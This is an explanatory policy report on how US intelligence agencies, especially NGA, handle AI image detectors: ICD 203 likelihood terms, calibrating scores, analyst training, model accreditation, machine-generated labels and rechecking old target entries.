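Any machine score in an American intelligence report must comply with Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015). The directive requires analysts to be objective, to use all available sources and to meet nine standards of tradecraft. These include describing the quality of their sources, explaining their uncertainty, separating evidence from assumptions, considering alternatives and saying why a judgement has changed.

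The directive also gives percentages for the words that analysts use to express likelihood:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

Likelihood is separate from confidence, which describes how good the evidence and reasoning are. Analysts are not allowed to put a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence, because readers could confuse the two.

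The term "confidence score" is therefore misleading here, because a detector's score is at best a likelihood, and only if someone has calibrated it for the right base rate. A score of 0.9 looks like "very likely", but when launchers are much rarer in the search than in the test, the true probability can be below the range for "almost no chance".

The score can still be part of the evidence. An analyst might write that a launcher is likely at a site, then explain in another sentence that confidence is low because the judgement is based on one hazy image and a detector that is usually wrong in that region. The analyst would still have to meet the directive's other requirements, such as considering whether the object could be a fuel lorry.

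Pierson's proposal that agencies retrain their models continuously makes it harder for analysts to meet the standard of explaining changes. If the count at a vehicle park rises from 70 to 90 in the week that engineers install a new model, the army may have brought in more vehicles, or the new model may count differently. Running the new model on the old images would show which. Pierson wants agencies to write doctrine on how finished reports should reflect machine confidence and error, and a rule about comparing models in this way would be a useful part of it.

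### Training

The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) has a course called GEOINT Responsible AI Training (GREAT) for people who build or use its AI. The agency says the course teaches them to assess risk and responsibility. It held pilot classes in spring 2024 and said it would ask everyone who took the certification to sign a pledge to develop or use AI responsibly (NGA, 2024).

The agency's ambitions have since grown. In Breaking Defense's *AI ‘blueprint’ coming soon to NGA to help ‘operationalize’ GEOINT* (2026), NGA's director, Lieutenant General Michelle Bredenkamp, says she wants every employee to have "AI literacy tools" and NGA to become an "AI first organization". She also says people will remain "in the loop on decisions that matter the most". Novelly's *AI skills are becoming part of the hiring baseline* (2026) reports that the agency is making AI skills part of its core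 job expectations.

NGA does not appear to have published a comparison of analysts' errors before and after the training. Evidence from elsewhere suggests that general knowledge of AI may not be enough. Such knowledge did not explain the West Point cadets' resistance to wrong advice, and a general warning about missed targets did not help the Sandia volunteers. Teaching intelligence analysts about specific flaws did help them judge AI-generated photographs. The equivalent for a detector would be to show analysts the mistakes it makes, such as marking sheds as trucks or missing snow-covered launchers, and let them practise catching such errors.

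### Accreditation and labels

In September 2024 NGA began a pilot scheme, the Accreditation of GEOINT AI Models (AGAIM), to accredit computer vision models. According to the agency's announcement, accreditation evaluates the "methodology and robustness" of the way a programme develops and tests its model, so it does not necessarily include a new test of the model's accuracy on NGA's own images.

Whitworth said in May 2025 that the agency had set criteria for a model card, which is a standard summary of a model and its performance. It had also accredited two models, one used by NGA Maven and the other developed by another intelligence organisation. He wanted accreditation to reduce the risk of catastrophic errors but also to be quick and repeatable.

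SpaceNews' *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence* reports that NGA opened the scheme to companies in 2026 through a 90-day campaign. The campaign was due to end on 21 July, according to SpaceWatch.Global's *GEOINT 2026* (2026). Companies with accredited models could have an advantage in winning government contracts.

NGA's announcements give no pass mark, error rates or test conditions. Some secrecy is reasonable, since an opponent could exploit a model's published weaknesses. But outsiders can't tell whether an accredited model finds 95 percent of launchers or 60 percent, or whether anyone tested it in snow. With continuous retraining, an accreditation also may not apply to the model that replaces the accredited one.

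Accrediting a model also does not show how well people will work with it. *Usable Is Not Enough* cites research showing that a more accurate AI doesn't automatically make the human–AI team more accurate. *READY or Not* proposes measuring how often human review succeeds, or at least stating openly what is assumed about it, and then assessing the whole system. Adding this to accreditation would mean giving analysts the model's output on images with known contents and counting the errors in their final reports.

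NGA's other measure is the "machine-generated GEOINT" label. Software fills it in for each product, and Whitworth said it lets commanders and the president ask further questions. An NGA spokesperson told Freedberg the agency could not publicly release the template or its full text.

The label shows who or what did the work, but its public description includes no mention of an error rate. The label may make some readers more careful and lead others to dismiss accurate products. It is also unclear what label a product gets if an analyst accepted 200 boxes after spending one second on each. Readers might reasonably care more about how quickly the analyst reviewed the boxes than about whether software sent the email.

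### Re-verifying old entries

The last safeguard would give each database entry an expiry date. After that date, nobody could put the site on a strike list until an analyst had established again what the site was for.

The evidence for this comes from mistaken strikes, including Minab, not from any trial. Reviewers had revalidated the Minab entry several times, so a rule that only required another review might have changed nothing. The rule would have to specify what a review involves, such as a current image and at least one source other than imagery. Shanahan suspects that newer images of Minab looked much like the older ones, though he says he has few facts about the case. If he is right, the non-imagery source would matter more than the current image.

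Rechecking a target list would take considerable work but would be manageable in peacetime. If each check took half an hour (an invented figure), checking 13,000 targets, the number struck in Iran, would take 6,500 hours, or about two months for 20 analysts. Software could put the oldest entries and those with visible changes first. Shanahan thinks Central Command probably had too few targeting experts. A command with too few experts would have to recheck its list more slowly or shorten it.
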